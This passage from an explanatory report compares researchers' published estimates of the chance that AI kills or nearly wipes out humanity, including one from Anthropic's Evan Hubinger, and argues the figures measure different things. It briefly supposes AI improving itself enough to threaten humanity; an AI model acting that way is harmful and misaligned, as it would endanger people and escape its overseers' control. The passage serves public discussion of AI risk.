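In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes Hubinger's post on the chance of AI killing everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over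 10%* (2026) adds that he called the risk from existing models low but worried that AI might soon improve itself enough to threaten humanity.

Hubinger's estimate is a much stronger claim than the same number in the table. He was talking about the death of everyone within ten years, while the panel's experts gave a 5% chance by 2050, even with rapid progress, to a disaster that most people could survive. He knows Anthropic's unreleased models and its safety research far better than almost any panellist. But he is one person, he chose a career in preventing this danger, and his estimate spread because it was frightening, whereas a colleague's private estimate of 0.5% would not have made headlines.

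Other personal estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no deadline, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a lower figure from the prediction site Metaculus, where forecasters in March 2026 put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

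Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because they are estimates of different things. It is more useful to ask what would change each person's estimate. Hubinger's depends heavily on self-improvement, so his estimate for the decade should fall if AI companies' progress stopped accelerating for several years. Williams's would no longer apply if governments agreed to slow AI development, and he could then give a much lower number without changing his mind about anything.
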